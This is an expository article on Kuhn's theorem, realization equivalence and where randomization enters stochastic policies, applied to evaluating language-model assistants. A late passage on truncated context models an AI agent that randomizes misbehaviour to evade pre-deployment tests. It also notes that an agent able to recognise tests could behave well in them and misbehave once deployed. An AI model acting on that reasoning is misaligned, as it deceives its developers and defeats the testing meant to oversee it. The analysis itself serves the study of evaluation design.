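# Realization Equivalence and the Timing of Randomization in Evaluating Stochastic Policies

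## Randomized policies and the points at which chance enters

A policy is a rule that specifies, for each situation an agent can be in, either an action or a probability for each available action. Game theorists call this a strategy. A policy is randomized, or stochastic, when some of those probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, so that two runs in identical circumstances can turn out differently. For example, poker players bluff at random to stay unpredictable, and a language model draws nearly every word from a probability distribution.

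Chance can enter a randomized policy at different points. An agent can flip all its coins before it starts and then follow the resulting plan, or it can flip a coin each time it has to act. It can also flip before or after some uncertain event. Policies that differ in these ways may still produce the same results with the same frequencies, so anyone comparing or certifying them needs to know which differences an evaluation can ignore. Most of the vocabulary for answering that question comes from the game theory of the early 1950s.

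### Trees, plans and draws

Game theorists draw a situation with several moves as a tree, and Farina (2024) sets out the standard version in *Foundations of extensive-form games*. Each branching point, or node, belongs to one player, who picks one of the outgoing branches, and play continues to an end point, or leaf. At some nodes a fictitious player called chance moves with fixed, known probabilities, as a dealer does with a shuffled deck. Players often can't see everything that has happened, so each player's nodes are grouped into information sets, and the player cannot tell apart the nodes within a set when acting. In Farina's example of three-card poker, a player who holds the Queen cannot tell whether the opponent has the King or the Jack, so those two nodes form one information set.

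In a smaller example, an assistant answers two questions from a user, each in a formal or a casual tone. Its owner wants both answers to be formal in half of all conversations and both to be casual in the other half. The tree has four leaves (formal twice, casual twice, and the two mixed cases). The assistant's input at the second question includes its first answer, so it has three information sets: the first question, the second question after a formal answer, and the second question after a casual answer.

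A pure plan contains no chance. It names one action for every information set, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 pure plans here. Some of them differ only in what they prescribe for situations they rule out. For example, a plan that opens formally still has to say what the assistant would do after a casual opening. Battigalli, Leonetti and Maccheroni (2019), in *Behavioral Equivalence of Extensive Game Structures*, recall the mathematician Harold Kuhn's result that two pure plans lead to the same leaf against every behavior of the others exactly when they leave the same information sets of the agent reachable and prescribe the same actions there. By that test, the eight plans fall into four groups, one for each leaf.

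In *Behavior strategies and Kuhn's Theorem*, Maschler, Solan and Zamir (2013) explain two ways to add chance. A mixed strategy, or one-time draw, is a probability distribution over pure plans, from which the agent picks a whole plan at the outset. In a behavior strategy, or step-by-step draw, the agent picks an action at random, independently, at each information set it reaches. The owner's wish fits either form. As a mixed strategy, it puts probability ½ on a plan that is formal throughout and ½ on one that is casual throughout. As a behavior strategy, it gives each tone probability ½ at the first question and repeats the chosen tone with probability 1 at the second.

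The step-by-step form is much more compact. A behavior strategy for the assistant takes three free numbers, compared with seven for a mixed strategy. The gap widens quickly. An exercise in Bonanno's (2015) open-access game theory textbook has four information sets, one with two choices and the others with three each. There, a mixed strategy takes 53 numbers and a behavior strategy takes 7.

Whether every policy of one form has a counterpart in the other depends on memory. In Farina's definition, a player has perfect recall if, for any two nodes in the same information set, the player takes the same sequence of actions to reach each one. Kuhn's 1953 theorem guarantees that a counterpart exists under that condition. If the second question went to a copy of the assistant that had no access to the first answer, the condition would fail, and no step-by-step draw could produce the owner's half-and-half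 split.

### When two policies count as the same

The outcome distribution of a policy is the probability of each complete course of play, or, for an assistant, of each complete transcript. Both versions of the owner's policy give probability ½ to formal twice and ½ to casual twice. An assistant that flips a fresh coin at each question instead reaches each of the four leaves with probability ¼, so half of its conversations change tone midway. An evaluator who records only the share of formal answers at each question will miss this difference, because that share is one half for all three assistants.

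Two policies of one agent are realization equivalent if they give the same outcome distribution against every possible behavior of the other players and of the environment. "Every" sounds like an impossible amount of checking, but the tree makes it manageable. The probability of reaching a leaf *z* splits into two factors:

$$P(z) = r(z)\cdot q(z)$$

Here *q(z)* is the contribution of the other players and chance to the probability of reaching leaf *z*, and *r(z)* is the agent's contribution. For a behavior strategy, *r(z)* is the product of the probabilities of the agent's own actions along the path to *z*. For a mixed strategy, it is the total probability of all pure plans that contain those actions. If two strategies have the same *r(z)* at every leaf, they produce the same outcome distribution against any opponents. *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form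 Games* (2025) defines realization equivalence in the same way, as equal probability of reaching each leaf when everyone else plays toward it.

A worked example from Bonanno shows the problem with a weaker check. Player 1 chooses *a* or *b*, and in either case player 2 then chooses *c* or *d*. Player 1 moves again only after *b* and *d*, choosing *e* or *f*. Player 1's mixed strategy puts probabilities 1/12, 4/12, 2/12 and 5/12 on the plans *ae*, *af*, *be* and *bf*. Her behavior strategy plays *a* with probability 5/12 and, if she moves again, *e* with probability 2/7. Against an opponent who plays *c* with probability 1/3, Bonanno calculates the same distribution over the five leaves for both strategies: 5/36, 10/36, 7/36, 4/36 and 10/36. The values of *r(z)* also agree at all five leaves, so the two strategies produce matching distributions against any opponent.

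If we change the 2/7 to 9/10, no number of trials against an opponent who always plays *c* will reveal the change, because the game ends before player 1's second move. Against an opponent who always plays *d*, the two policies behave differently. A test suite in which the simulated users never push back has the same weakness as an opponent who always plays *c*. It can show only that two policies agree in that environment, which is a much weaker claim than realization equivalence.

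The definition also treats policies as equivalent when they differ only in how their choices are linked across situations that never occur together. Suppose a user will ask just one question, about either tax or cooking. One assistant chooses with equal probability between "formal for both topics" and "casual for both topics". Another chooses with equal probability between "formal for tax, casual for cooking" and the reverse. Whichever topic comes up, each assistant is formal with probability ½, so the two are realization equivalent, and both are equivalent to an assistant that flips a fair coin after seeing the topic. The first assistant's plans always use the same tone for both topics and the second's always use different tones, but a single conversation covers only one topic, so it cannot reveal this difference.

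Mixed strategies have many more of these hidden differences than behavior strategies, which have very few. In *Behavior Strategies in Finite Games*, a RAND Corporation working paper, Thompson (1952) showed that equivalent behavior strategies can differ only at information sets that the agent's own choices put out of reach. Thompson calls two strategies equivalent if they give the same expected payoff against all strategies of the opponents and for every assignment of payoffs to leaves. This is equivalent to the definition above, because a payoff of 1 at a single leaf and 0 everywhere else has an expected value equal to the probability of that leaf.

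The words "for all payoffs" matter there. As Battigalli and colleagues stress, realization equivalence depends on the tree and on what each player can tell apart, not on the scores at the leaves. Equivalent policies must earn equal average scores under every scoring rule, but equal averages under one rule don't prove equivalence, since that rule may give two different leaves the same score. For example, a rubric that grades only factual accuracy would give all the assistants above the same score.

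### Two questions of timing under one name

Writers on randomization use "ex ante" in two senses. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (Foo and Schipper, 2025) follows the game theorists' usage, in which a player randomizes "ex ante" by drawing a complete strategy once at the start, or "interim" by drawing an action at each information set.

Decision theorists classify a randomization by whether it comes before or after an uncertain event is resolved. Saito (2011), in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, calls it ex ante if it comes before the state of the world is realized and ex post if it comes after. In his example, an urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportion, and a bet pays 1 for naming the color drawn. In the ex-ante version, the bettor flips a fair coin to choose a color before the ball is drawn. Once the coin has landed, she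 holds an ordinary bet on, say, red, and the uncertainty about the urn remains. In the ex-post version, the ball is drawn first, and a coin then decides whether she gets 1 or 0, regardless of the ball's color. Whichever color is drawn, her chance of winning is one half in both versions. An evaluator who averages over known odds has no reason to prefer either, though the order matters under some other criteria.

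Saito remarks that in the literature on games with ambiguity-averse players (players who dislike uncertainty to which they cannot attach a single probability), mixed strategies correspond to ex-ante randomizations. This probably explains why the two usages are so easily confused, but they are independent. A one-time draw at the start of a conversation may come after the event that matters, if the ball is already under a cloth. Step-by-step draws can come both before and after the event. Suppose somebody picks the reader of the assistant's transcript, whose taste in tone is unknown, between the first and second questions. An assistant that flips a coin at each question then makes its first draw before the event and its second after it.

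From here on, "one-time draw" and "step-by-step draw" refer to how often the agent draws. "Ex-ante randomization" and "ex-post randomization" refer only to whether the draw comes before or after the uncertain event. Ex-ante randomization is a lottery over options, and ex-post randomization is a lottery within each state.

### A language model as a policy

A language model fits these definitions closely. It writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any text so far it computes a score for each token that could come next. Each possible text so far is an information set, and the tokens are the actions. A sampling rule converts the scores *s* into probabilities:

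$$p(v \mid \text{text}) = \frac{e^{s_v/T}}{\sum_w e^{s_w/T}}$$

*T* is the temperature. Lowering it concentrates probability on the highest-scoring token, and in the limit of zero the model always picks that token, which leaves a pure plan. Raising it spreads the probability more evenly across tokens.

Temperature can change the correlation between answers without changing the distribution of any single answer. Suppose an assistant sets its tone, formal or informal, with one token per answer. At the first question the two tones have equal scores, and at the second the tone already in use scores 3 points higher. The two answers match in about 95 percent of conversations at temperature 1 and about 82 percent at temperature 2. At both temperatures, half of the answers to each question are formal.

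To choose a token, a typical sampler lays the token probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draws a random number between 0 and 1, and picks the token on whose stretch the number falls. The random numbers come from a generator that computes its whole sequence from one starting number, the seed. Fixing the seed therefore fixes the random number for every token, so each text that could arise has one definite next token. This is a pure plan, and picking the seed at random before the conversation is a one-time draw from a very large collection of pure plans. Drawing fresh, independent random numbers at every token is instead a behavior strategy. In a single conversation, the two methods give the same distribution of outcomes (provided the generator's numbers are as good as independent ones), because each random number is used only once.

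Nobody could write such a plan out in full, since it covers every text the model might ever face, but the seed specifies it without a list. Choosing a complete plan at the outset is harder for human players. Foo and Schipper point out that a player who is not yet aware of all her possible actions cannot mix over complete strategies at the outset, because she cannot conceive of them all. A seed fixes a plan only if the computation of the scores is reproducible. On shared hardware, the scores can shift slightly with whatever else the server is processing, and then the same seed may produce different texts.

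### Where a deployed system makes its draws

Chance can enter a deployed system at four or more points, including the seed. The owner of the two-question assistant could use any of them to get an even split between formal and casual.

| Where chance enters | What the draw fixes | How the assistant comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | The model's internal parameters, through random starting values and the order of the training data | One tone for all users while the model is in service |
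| System prompt | The operator's standing instructions, placed ahead of every conversation | One tone for all conversations under that prompt |
| Conversation | A seed, or a persona chosen at the opening | One tone per conversation, with a new draw for the next |
| Token | The next token, given the text so far | The tone appears with the first telling word, and later tokens keep to it |

A user who has a single conversation faces the same odds in all four cases, ½ for formal twice and ½ for casual twice, so the four designs are realization equivalent on the tree of one conversation. Equivalence depends on the tree, so an evaluator has to decide what counts as one complete course of play before comparing two policies. Over a thousand conversations, a single draw in the training run makes all of them formal or all of them casual, whereas a separate draw for each conversation gives about five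 hundred of each. This difference becomes serious when the copies share a fault instead of a tone.

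## Turning a single draw at the start into draws at each step

The proof of Kuhn's theorem gives a method for converting a one-time draw into step-by-step draws. The same method correctly merges several policies into one, and working through it shows exactly what goes wrong when an agent forgets.

### Kuhn's theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns one agent in a finite tree. If the agent has perfect recall, every mixed strategy is realization equivalent to some behavior strategy, and vice versa.

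Converting a mixed strategy requires knowing which plans could have brought the agent to a given information set *I*. A pure plan allows *I* if it contains all of the agent's own actions on the way there. Let *W(I)* be the total probability of the plans that allow *I*, and let *W(I, a)* be the total probability of the plans that allow *I* and take action *a* there. The behavior strategy then takes *a* with probability

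$$b(a\mid I)=\frac{W(I,a)}{W(I)}$$

This is a conditional probability. Among the plans that could have led to *I*, it is the share that prescribes *a*.

The textbook proof, which Foo and Schipper adapt for their own extension, has three steps. The first checks that the formula gives a single answer for the whole information set. An information set can contain several nodes, and *W(I)* would be ambiguous if different plans led to different nodes. Perfect recall rules this out because the agent passes through the same information sets of its own, and takes the same actions there, on the way to every node in *I*. A plan that allows one of the nodes therefore allows all of them.

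The ratios must also be probabilities. Every plan that allows *I* specifies exactly one action there, so the values of *W(I, a)* for the different actions add up to *W(I)*, and the ratios add up to 1.

The last step shows that the two strategies agree at every leaf. Take a leaf *z*, and let the agent's information sets on the path to it be *I*₁, …, *I*ₗ, with actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₗ. The plans that allow *I*₂ are exactly the plans that allow *I*₁ and take *a*₁ there, so *W(I*₂*)* = *W(I*₁*, a*₁*)*, and the same holds further along the path. The agent's contribution to the probability of *z* is the product of its action probabilities:

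$$r(z)=\frac{W(I_1,a_1)}{W(I_1)}\cdot\frac{W(I_2,a_2)}{W(I_2)}\cdots\frac{W(I_l,a_l)}{W(I_l)}=\frac{W(I_l,a_l)}{W(I_1)}$$

Each numerator cancels the next denominator. Every plan allows the agent's first information set, so *W(I*₁*)* is 1. The product therefore equals the total probability of the plans that contain all of the agent's actions on the path, which is how *r(z)* is defined for the mixed strategy. If no plan with positive probability leads to *z*, then *r(z)* is zero, and the product is too, because one factor on the path has a numerator of zero and a positive denominator. Both strategies have the same *r(z)* at every leaf, so they are realization equivalent.

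The two-question assistant gives a numerical example of the cancellation. Suppose its owner wants 40 percent of conversations formal throughout, 40 percent casual throughout, and 20 percent formal at first and casual afterwards. All plans allow the first question, and those that open formally have a total weight of 0.6, so the assistant opens formally with probability 0.6. Plans that stay formal make up 0.4 of that weight, so after a formal answer the assistant stays formal with probability 0.4/0.6, or 2/3, and switches to casual with probability 0.2/0.6, or 1/3. After a casual answer it always stays casual. The probability of formal followed by casual is therefore 0.6 × 0.2/0.6 = 0.2, as the owner wanted.

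The reverse construction is simpler. Sakos (2025), in *Lecture 13*, a set of course notes with a compact proof of both halves of the theorem, gives each pure plan a probability equal to the product of the step-by-step probabilities of all its actions:

$$\sigma(s)=\prod_{I} b(s(I)\mid I)$$

This amounts to flipping every coin in advance, including coins for situations that may never arise, and writing down the results. The probability of a leaf is the sum of the probabilities of the plans that contain the actions on its path. These probabilities have the same factors for the path, and the factors for all other information sets sum to 1, so the total is the product along the path, as in the behavior strategy.

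Converting a mixture to step-by-step form and back does not always return the original mixture. The owner's original policy was an even mixture of "formal whatever happens" and "casual whatever happens". The reverse construction turns its step-by-step form into an even mixture of "open formally and then repeat your first tone" and "open casually and then repeat your first tone". The two mixtures differ only in what each plan prescribes after an opening it never makes.

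### Situations that play never reaches

If no plan with positive probability allows an information set, *W(I)* is zero and the conversion formula gives 0/0. *W(I, a)* is known as a realization weight, and *Computational Complexity of Computing a Quasi-Proper Equilibrium* (2021) notes the same problem in recovering action probabilities from such weights after an earlier action of probability zero. Foo and Schipper and Sakos assign equal probabilities to all actions in this case, but any other probabilities would work because the proof never uses them.

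For this reason, the equivalent behavior strategy is often not unique. If an assistant always opens formally, its outcome distribution is the same no matter how it would continue after a casual opening. An auditor who reconstructs its policy from transcripts has to guess that continuation, and more transcripts don't help because none of them contains a casual opening.

This matters if somebody can put the assistant in the missing situation. Some interfaces let a user edit the assistant's earlier answers or supply the beginning of a reply. A user who replaces the formal opening with a casual one adds a move to the tree, and two policies that were equivalent on the old tree may differ on the new one.

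Samples also can't show that a situation can never occur. If 1,000 conversations all open formally, the true rate of casual openings could still be as high as about 0.3 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, a million conversations would contain about 3,000 casual openings, each followed by a second answer that nobody has examined.

The formula still works when a situation is missing from the data only because the simulated users never led the agent there, since *W(I)* counts only the agent's own actions. The evaluator can get the missing data by changing the simulated users.

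### Merging two policies

Suppose an operator has two policies, P and Q, for a task with two steps, and uses each for half of all runs. P reaches step two with probability 0.9 and then always succeeds. Q reaches step two with probability 0.1 and then always fails. Averaging the two policies' probabilities at each step gives the wrong answer for the combined system.

| | Reaches step two | Succeeds at step two, once there | Succeeds overall |
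|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Q | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain average of the probabilities | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Average weighted by arrival | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

The true success rate is half of 0.9 plus half of 0, or 0.45. The plain average is wrong because it weights P and Q equally at step two, even though nine out of ten runs that get there come from P. If Q succeeded at step two and P failed, the true rate would be 0.05 and the plain average would still be 0.25, so the error can make a system look much worse or much better than it is.

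Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, give the correct rule for two policies π₁ and π₂ with mixing weights λ₁ and λ₂:

$$\sigma(a\mid I)=\frac{\lambda_1x_1(I)\,\pi_1(a\mid I)+\lambda_2x_2(I)\,\pi_2(a\mid I)}{\lambda_1x_1(I)+\lambda_2x_2(I)}$$

Here *x*₁*(I)* is the product of the probabilities that π₁ gives to the agent's own actions on the way to *I*, and *x*₂*(I)* is the same for π₂. This is Kuhn's formula again, with policies in place of pure plans. *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium* (2014) states the general result that, under perfect recall, any probability distribution over finitely many behavior strategies is realization equivalent to a single behavior strategy.

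The weights depend only on the agent's own actions. The other players and chance multiply both policies' arrival probabilities by the same factor, which cancels. The same merged policy is therefore correct against every opponent and does not have to be recomputed when the environment changes.

Plain averaging describes a different system, one that flips a new coin between P and Q at every step, so it might get through step one with P's skill and then fail at step two like Q. The same distinction applies to language models. Sending each conversation at random to one of two models produces the arrival-weighted mixture, while averaging the two models' next-token probabilities with fixed weights produces a system that can switch between them mid-sentence. Test results for one of these systems don't apply to the other.

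### Averaging in game-learning algorithms

Programs that learn games by playing against themselves often need this merging rule. In fictitious play, a method from 1951, each player repeatedly picks a best response to the opponents' average past behavior. In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by deviating alone. Each average is a mixture of complete past strategies. *Offline Fictitious Self-Play for Competitive Games* (2024) explains that, with the common choice of step sizes, this mixture is equivalent to choosing each of *K* past strategies with probability 1/*K*.

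An earlier algorithm that Heinrich and Silver describe stores a behavior strategy, rather than a list of complete plans, and updates it with the arrival-weighted formula, so time and memory grow only linearly. But each update must still visit every information set, and *Offline Fictitious Self-Play* points out that this takes too much computation for large games.

Sampling avoids the problem. The program plays whole episodes, each with one past strategy chosen in proportion to its weight, and records every situation together with the action taken. It then trains a classifier to predict the action from the situation. With P and Q above, 1,000 episodes would give about 450 records of success at step two from P and 50 records of failure from Q, from which the classifier would learn the correct 0.9. The records need no reweighting, as long as the opponents behave the same way in all the episodes.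 Balancing the data by taking the same number of step-two records from each policy would give 0.5 again.

Heinrich and Silver built this idea into Neural Fictitious Self-Play, in which one neural network learns a best response and another learns the agent's average past behavior. In Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with six cards, the learned strategies' exploitability (the average amount that best-responding opponents can win against them) fell to 0.06. The exact algorithm typically needs about 1,000 full passes to reach that level. Heinrich and Silver trained the averaging network on a random sample of the agent's whole history. When they used a sliding window of recent behavior instead, learning diverged, probably because the window drops older strategies and the network no longer learns the average that the convergence result is about.

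Counterfactual regret minimization, the other main family of methods for games like poker, works on one information set at a time. It keeps a running total of each action's regret, which is how much better that action would have done than the strategy played, and it plays actions with higher regret more often. In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategy over all rounds is guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium. This guarantee does not hold for an unweighted average, so here too the average weights each round's action probabilities by the player's own probability of reaching the information set.

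Rounding errors can make even the correct formula produce invalid probabilities. *A Generalized Extensive-Form Fictitious Play Algorithm* (2023) reports that in a direct implementation of the step-by-step update, these errors accumulated until the probabilities at an information set no longer formed a proper distribution.

### An assistant that forgets its first answer

Maschler and colleagues stress that without perfect recall, some mixed strategies can lack an equivalent behavior strategy, and some behavior strategies can lack an equivalent mixed strategy. The theorem fails for a different reason in each case.

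Suppose the assistant gets the second question without any record of its first answer. Then the situations "second question after a formal answer" and "second question after a casual answer" form a single information set. Let *p* be the probability of a formal first answer and *q* the probability of a formal second answer. With step-by-step draws, the assistant is formal twice with probability *pq* and casual twice with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). The owner wants each of these to be ½, so the two mixed cases must have probability 0. But the probability of a formal answer followed by a casual one, *p*(1 − *q*), is 0 only if *p* is 0 or *q* is 1. If *p* is 0, the assistant is never formal twice, and if *q* is 1, it is never casual twice.

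The assistant can't even approximate this. For the two outcomes to be equally likely, *q* must equal 1 − *p*, so each has probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most ¼. At least half of all conversations will therefore change tone midway.

The proof breaks at the step that needs *W(I)* to have a single value. "Formal throughout" allows one node of the merged information set and "casual throughout" allows the other, so *W(I)* differs between the nodes. The formula therefore assigns probability 1 to being formal at the first node and probability 1 to being casual at the second. The assistant can't tell the nodes apart, so it can't act differently at each.

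A one-time draw would still give the owner what she wants, as long as its result is kept. Foo and Schipper call such a mixture unplayable without perfect recall, because by the second move the player has forgotten her first. *Perfect recall and the informational contents of strategies in extensive games*, a 1994 Virginia Tech dissertation, seems to conclude the opposite. It identifies a condition weaker than perfect recall, called A-loss, under which a player who draws a complete plan can play as if she had perfect recall. Roughly, A-loss means that everything the player forgets can be traced to forgetting her own actions.

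These two claims are compatible because they make different assumptions about where the result of the draw is stored. If the operator draws "formal" or "casual" before the conversation and writes it into the instructions for both questions, the second copy of the assistant can tell from its instructions what the first answer must have been like, without seeing it. If the result was recorded only in the first answer, a second copy that can't see that answer can't recover the result. Thompson described the same problem in 1952 by treating the player as a team. He wrote that behavior strategies are the natural ones to study when the members can't agree on a common plan between plays and can't communicate well enough during play.

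A draw at the start can't replace information that arrived later. Suppose a user says in her first message that she is allergic to nuts, and the assistant no longer has this message when she asks for a recipe. The choice of plan can't reflect her allergy, because it was made before she mentioned it. This kind of forgetting violates A-loss.

The distinction also matters for computation. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) treats A-loss games as the easy cases because they can be solved in polynomial time. It shows that any game can be transformed into an equivalent A-loss game if its players always know whether they have already been at a decision point.

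*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) measures how much a player loses by forgetting as the ratio of what she obtains with perfect recall to what she obtains without it. In the two-question example, suppose an opponent secretly picks a tone, and the assistant scores 1 if both its answers have that tone and 0 otherwise. The assistant can guarantee an average of ½ with memory, but only ¼ if it has no memory and draws at each step, so the ratio is 2.

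### The absent-minded driver

The opposite failure requires a more unusual kind of forgetting. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, imagine a man in a bar planning his drive home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and if he misses both he spends the night in a motel (payoff 1). The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. Both exits are therefore in one information set even though they lie on the same path, which Piccione and Rubinstein call absentmindedness.

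He has only two pure plans. "Always exit" gives 0 and "always continue" gives 1. A one-time draw between them has an expected value between 0 and 1, so it can't beat "always continue", and it never gets him home.

If instead he draws afresh at each intersection and continues with probability *p*, he gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reaches the motel with probability *p*². His expected payoff is

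$$4p(1-p)+p^2=4p-3p^2$$

A fair coin gives an expected payoff of 1.25. The best choice is *p* = 2/3, which gives 4/3. He then takes the wrong exit with probability 1/3, gets home with probability 2/9, and sleeps in the motel with probability 4/9.

The reverse construction fails here because it requires a path to pass through each information set at most once. To get home, the driver has to continue and then exit at the same information set, but a pure plan specifies only one action there.

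Piccione and Rubinstein credit J. R. Isbell with showing in 1957 that a single decision maker's behavior strategy can beat every pure plan only if there is absentmindedness. This follows from the reverse construction. Without absentmindedness, every behavior strategy has the same expected payoff as some mixture of pure plans, and the average of a mixture can't be higher than its best member. Conversely, they prove that in any tree with absentmindedness there are payoffs for which a behavior strategy beats every pure plan.

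They also drew a more controversial conclusion from the example. Suppose the driver plans to continue with probability 2/3 and then reaches an intersection. He always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second two times out of three, so it seems reasonable for him to believe with probability 0.6 that he is at the first. If he now chooses a new *p* to maximize his expected payoff given this belief, he picks 1/3 instead of 2/3. He wants to change his plan even though he has learned nothing he didn't expect and his preferences are the same.

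Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that the considerations at the planning and action stages differ, but that this creates no paradox or inconsistency. A short calculation supports them if the driver controls only what he does at his current intersection and takes his behavior at the other as given. If he exits now, he gets 0 at the first intersection and 4 at the second, for an average of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues, he gets 1 at the second intersection and an average of 2 at the first, because he will then exit at the second with probability 1/3 and continue with probability 2/3. His average is again 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so he is indifferent and has no reason to depart from the plan. The contradiction appears only if he assumes that changing his mind now also changes what he does at the other intersection, but keeps a belief about his location based on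 the old plan. Piccione and Rubinstein themselves show that the optimal plan is consistent when the driver is modeled as a collection of separate selves.

Nobody in this exchange disputes the value of randomizing. A fresh draw at each intersection beats any plan drawn at the bar.

### The converse and later extensions

If every decision in a tree offers at least two actions, perfect recall is also necessary for every mixed strategy (a single draw at the start) to have an equivalent behavior strategy (a draw at each step). Foo and Schipper note that most textbooks leave this result out, although Kuhn proved it in 1953. Thompson had already proved it in a January 1952 working paper, where he credits Kuhn with the result that perfect recall is sufficient.

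The proof generalizes the example of the forgetful assistant. If perfect recall fails, some information set contains two nodes that the agent reaches by different behavior of its own. The proof mixes two plans with equal probability. One leads to the first node and does not take a certain action there. The other avoids the first node, leads to the second, and takes that action there. A behavior strategy cannot reproduce this mixture because it must give the action the same probability at both nodes, while the mixture requires zero at the first and a positive probability at the second.

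The converse implies only that at least one mixed strategy has no counterpart, and many others do have one. For example, the forgetful assistant can carry out a policy that flips a fair coin for each answer, because doing so requires no memory.

Aumann (1964), in *Mixed and behavior strategies in infinite extensive games*, extended the theorem to games with infinitely many moves or a continuous range of actions. In these games, the set of complete plans can be so large that it is hard to define a mixed strategy as a probability distribution over it. Aumann instead treated a mixed strategy as a random number drawn at the start, together with a rule that turns this number and the current situation into an action. The seed of a language model's sampler plays the same role as this random number.

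Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2022), in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form*, replace the game tree with a list of the decision points, the actions available at each, and what the decision maker can observe there. They don't require an explicit order of play. Perfect recall then means that what a player knows at each decision includes everything she knew at the previous one and what she did there. They prove both directions of the theorem in this setting, including for continuous actions. The result is useful for systems with many components whose order of action is hard to write down in advance.

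Foo and Schipper allow players who are unaware of some possible actions and may discover them during play. They find that perfect recall is no longer enough. In one of their examples, a player reaches a situation through an opponent's move that he cannot conceive of. The only explanation he can find is that he himself took an earlier action, *b*, which he never took. He hasn't forgotten anything, but he has made something up. A half-and-half mixture of two of his plans then has no equivalent behavior strategy. To restore the theorem, Foo and Schipper add a condition that excludes such delusions. The converse needs much more. It holds only if each player's awareness stays constant along every path, and they show by example that allowing awareness to grow is already too much. (The theorem also needs an extra condition when players use randomizing devices with unknown odds and judge them by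 the worst case.)

### Agents with a truncated context

A language model that receives the whole transcript at every step has perfect recall in Kuhn's sense, because the transcript contains everything the model has read and written so far (though not a choice that it never wrote down). But many agents run for longer than their context allows, so the software around the model cuts the oldest text or replaces it with a summary. Any two histories that leave the same visible text then belong to the same information set.

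Some designers deliberately make agents forget. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) gives the example of a medical system that looks for suitable blood donors and deletes what it knows about unsuitable patients. It also mentions teams whose members hold different information. Such a team can be treated as a single player with imperfect recall. Copies of one model working on separate parts of a task would fit this description.

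The effect of truncation depends on what is lost. If the agent loses only its own earlier choices, a draw made at the start and kept in the permanent instructions can keep its behavior consistent, as with the forgetful assistant. If it loses information from a user or a tool, the only remedy is to store that information somewhere. A test that uses only short conversations will reveal neither problem, because two agents may be equivalent on every conversation that fits in the context and differ as soon as the first message drops out.

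Truncation can also make an agent absentminded. An agent might retry a failing command until its visible context contains only identical failed attempts, so that it can't tell the tenth attempt from the hundredth. With the temperature at zero, it does the same thing every time, so if it doesn't give up now, it never will. With fresh randomness and a 10 percent chance of giving up at each attempt, it stops after ten attempts on average. A fixed seed also gets it out of the loop if the generator supplies a new number for each token, because the generator's state in effect tracks the number of steps, which the context no longer shows. If the software instead computes each random number from the visible text, the same text always leads to the same choice, and the agent is stuck again.

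A summary can also record an action the agent never took, such as backing up a database. The agent then has a false memory, like Foo and Schipper's deluded player. An evaluator who checks the summary only for omissions will miss this error.

Absentmindedness can also help an evaluator. Both *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* and *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* cite the testing of AI agents in simulated environments before deployment as an application of imperfect recall. In a simple version with the driver's payoffs, an agent faces one test and is then deployed, remembers nothing of the test, and can't tell the two apart. If it misbehaves in the test, its developers withdraw it and it gets 0. If it behaves in the test and misbehaves after deployment, it gets 4, and if it behaves both times, it gets 1. Its best policy is the driver's, so it misbehaves with probability 1/3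 on each occasion. With two such tests before deployment, the expected payoff is 4*p*² − 3*p*³, where *p* is the probability of behaving well, and the best probability of misbehaving falls to 1/9. With three tests, it falls to zero. The calculation assumes that the agent can't distinguish the tests from deployment. An agent that can recognize a test has a separate information set for it, so it can behave well there and misbehave afterwards.

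## Criteria under which the timing of the draw matters

An evaluator ranks policies using a criterion, a rule that scores what each policy does. Under the most common criteria, realization-equivalent policies always get the same score. Under some others, the score depends on whether the evaluator applies the criterion before or after the policy's random draw, so policies with identical outcome distributions can score very differently.

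### Expected value

Suppose an evaluator gives each leaf *z* a score *u(z)* and ranks policies by their expected score:

$$V=\sum_z P(z)\,u(z)$$

Equivalent policies have the same *P(z)*, so they get the same score. The evaluator could also score each pure plan separately and average the scores, weighted by the plans' probabilities. The result would be the same because *V* is linear in the probabilities.

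An evaluator can be linear in probabilities without being neutral about risk. A cautious investor might score an amount of money by its square root. She then prefers a sure $50 (score 7.1) to a fair coin toss for $100 or nothing (average score 5). But she doesn't mind whether the coin is tossed today or tomorrow, as long as her chance of $100 stays at one half.

A mixture's average score can't exceed that of its best member, so an evaluator who prefers a coin flip between two options to either option alone must be using a nonlinear criterion.

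### The worst tenth of outcomes

Safety evaluators often care more about bad outcomes than about the average, so they might score a policy by the mean of its worst tenth of runs. Suppose a policy draws one of two plans with equal probability, and one plan always yields 0 while the other always yields 10. Half of all runs yield 0, so the worst tenth is all zeros and the policy scores 0. An equivalent policy that draws step by step yields 0 and 10 in the same proportions, so it also scores 0. Any criterion that depends only on the pooled outcome distribution, whether or not it is linear, gives equivalent policies the same score.

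The tie disappears if the evaluator scores each plan separately and then averages the scores. One plan scores 0 and the other 10, for an average of 5. The step-by-step policy scores 0, so the one-time draw would look safer, although no user could tell the two policies apart.

Averaging the plans' separate scores in this way never makes a policy look worse than scoring the pooled runs does. The worst tenths of each plan's runs together make up a tenth of all runs, and their mean is the average of the separate scores. The mean of the pool's worst tenth must be at least as bad. Averaging variances can also make a policy look better than the pool does. Each plan here has a variance of 0, while the pool has a variance of 25, all from the difference between the plans.

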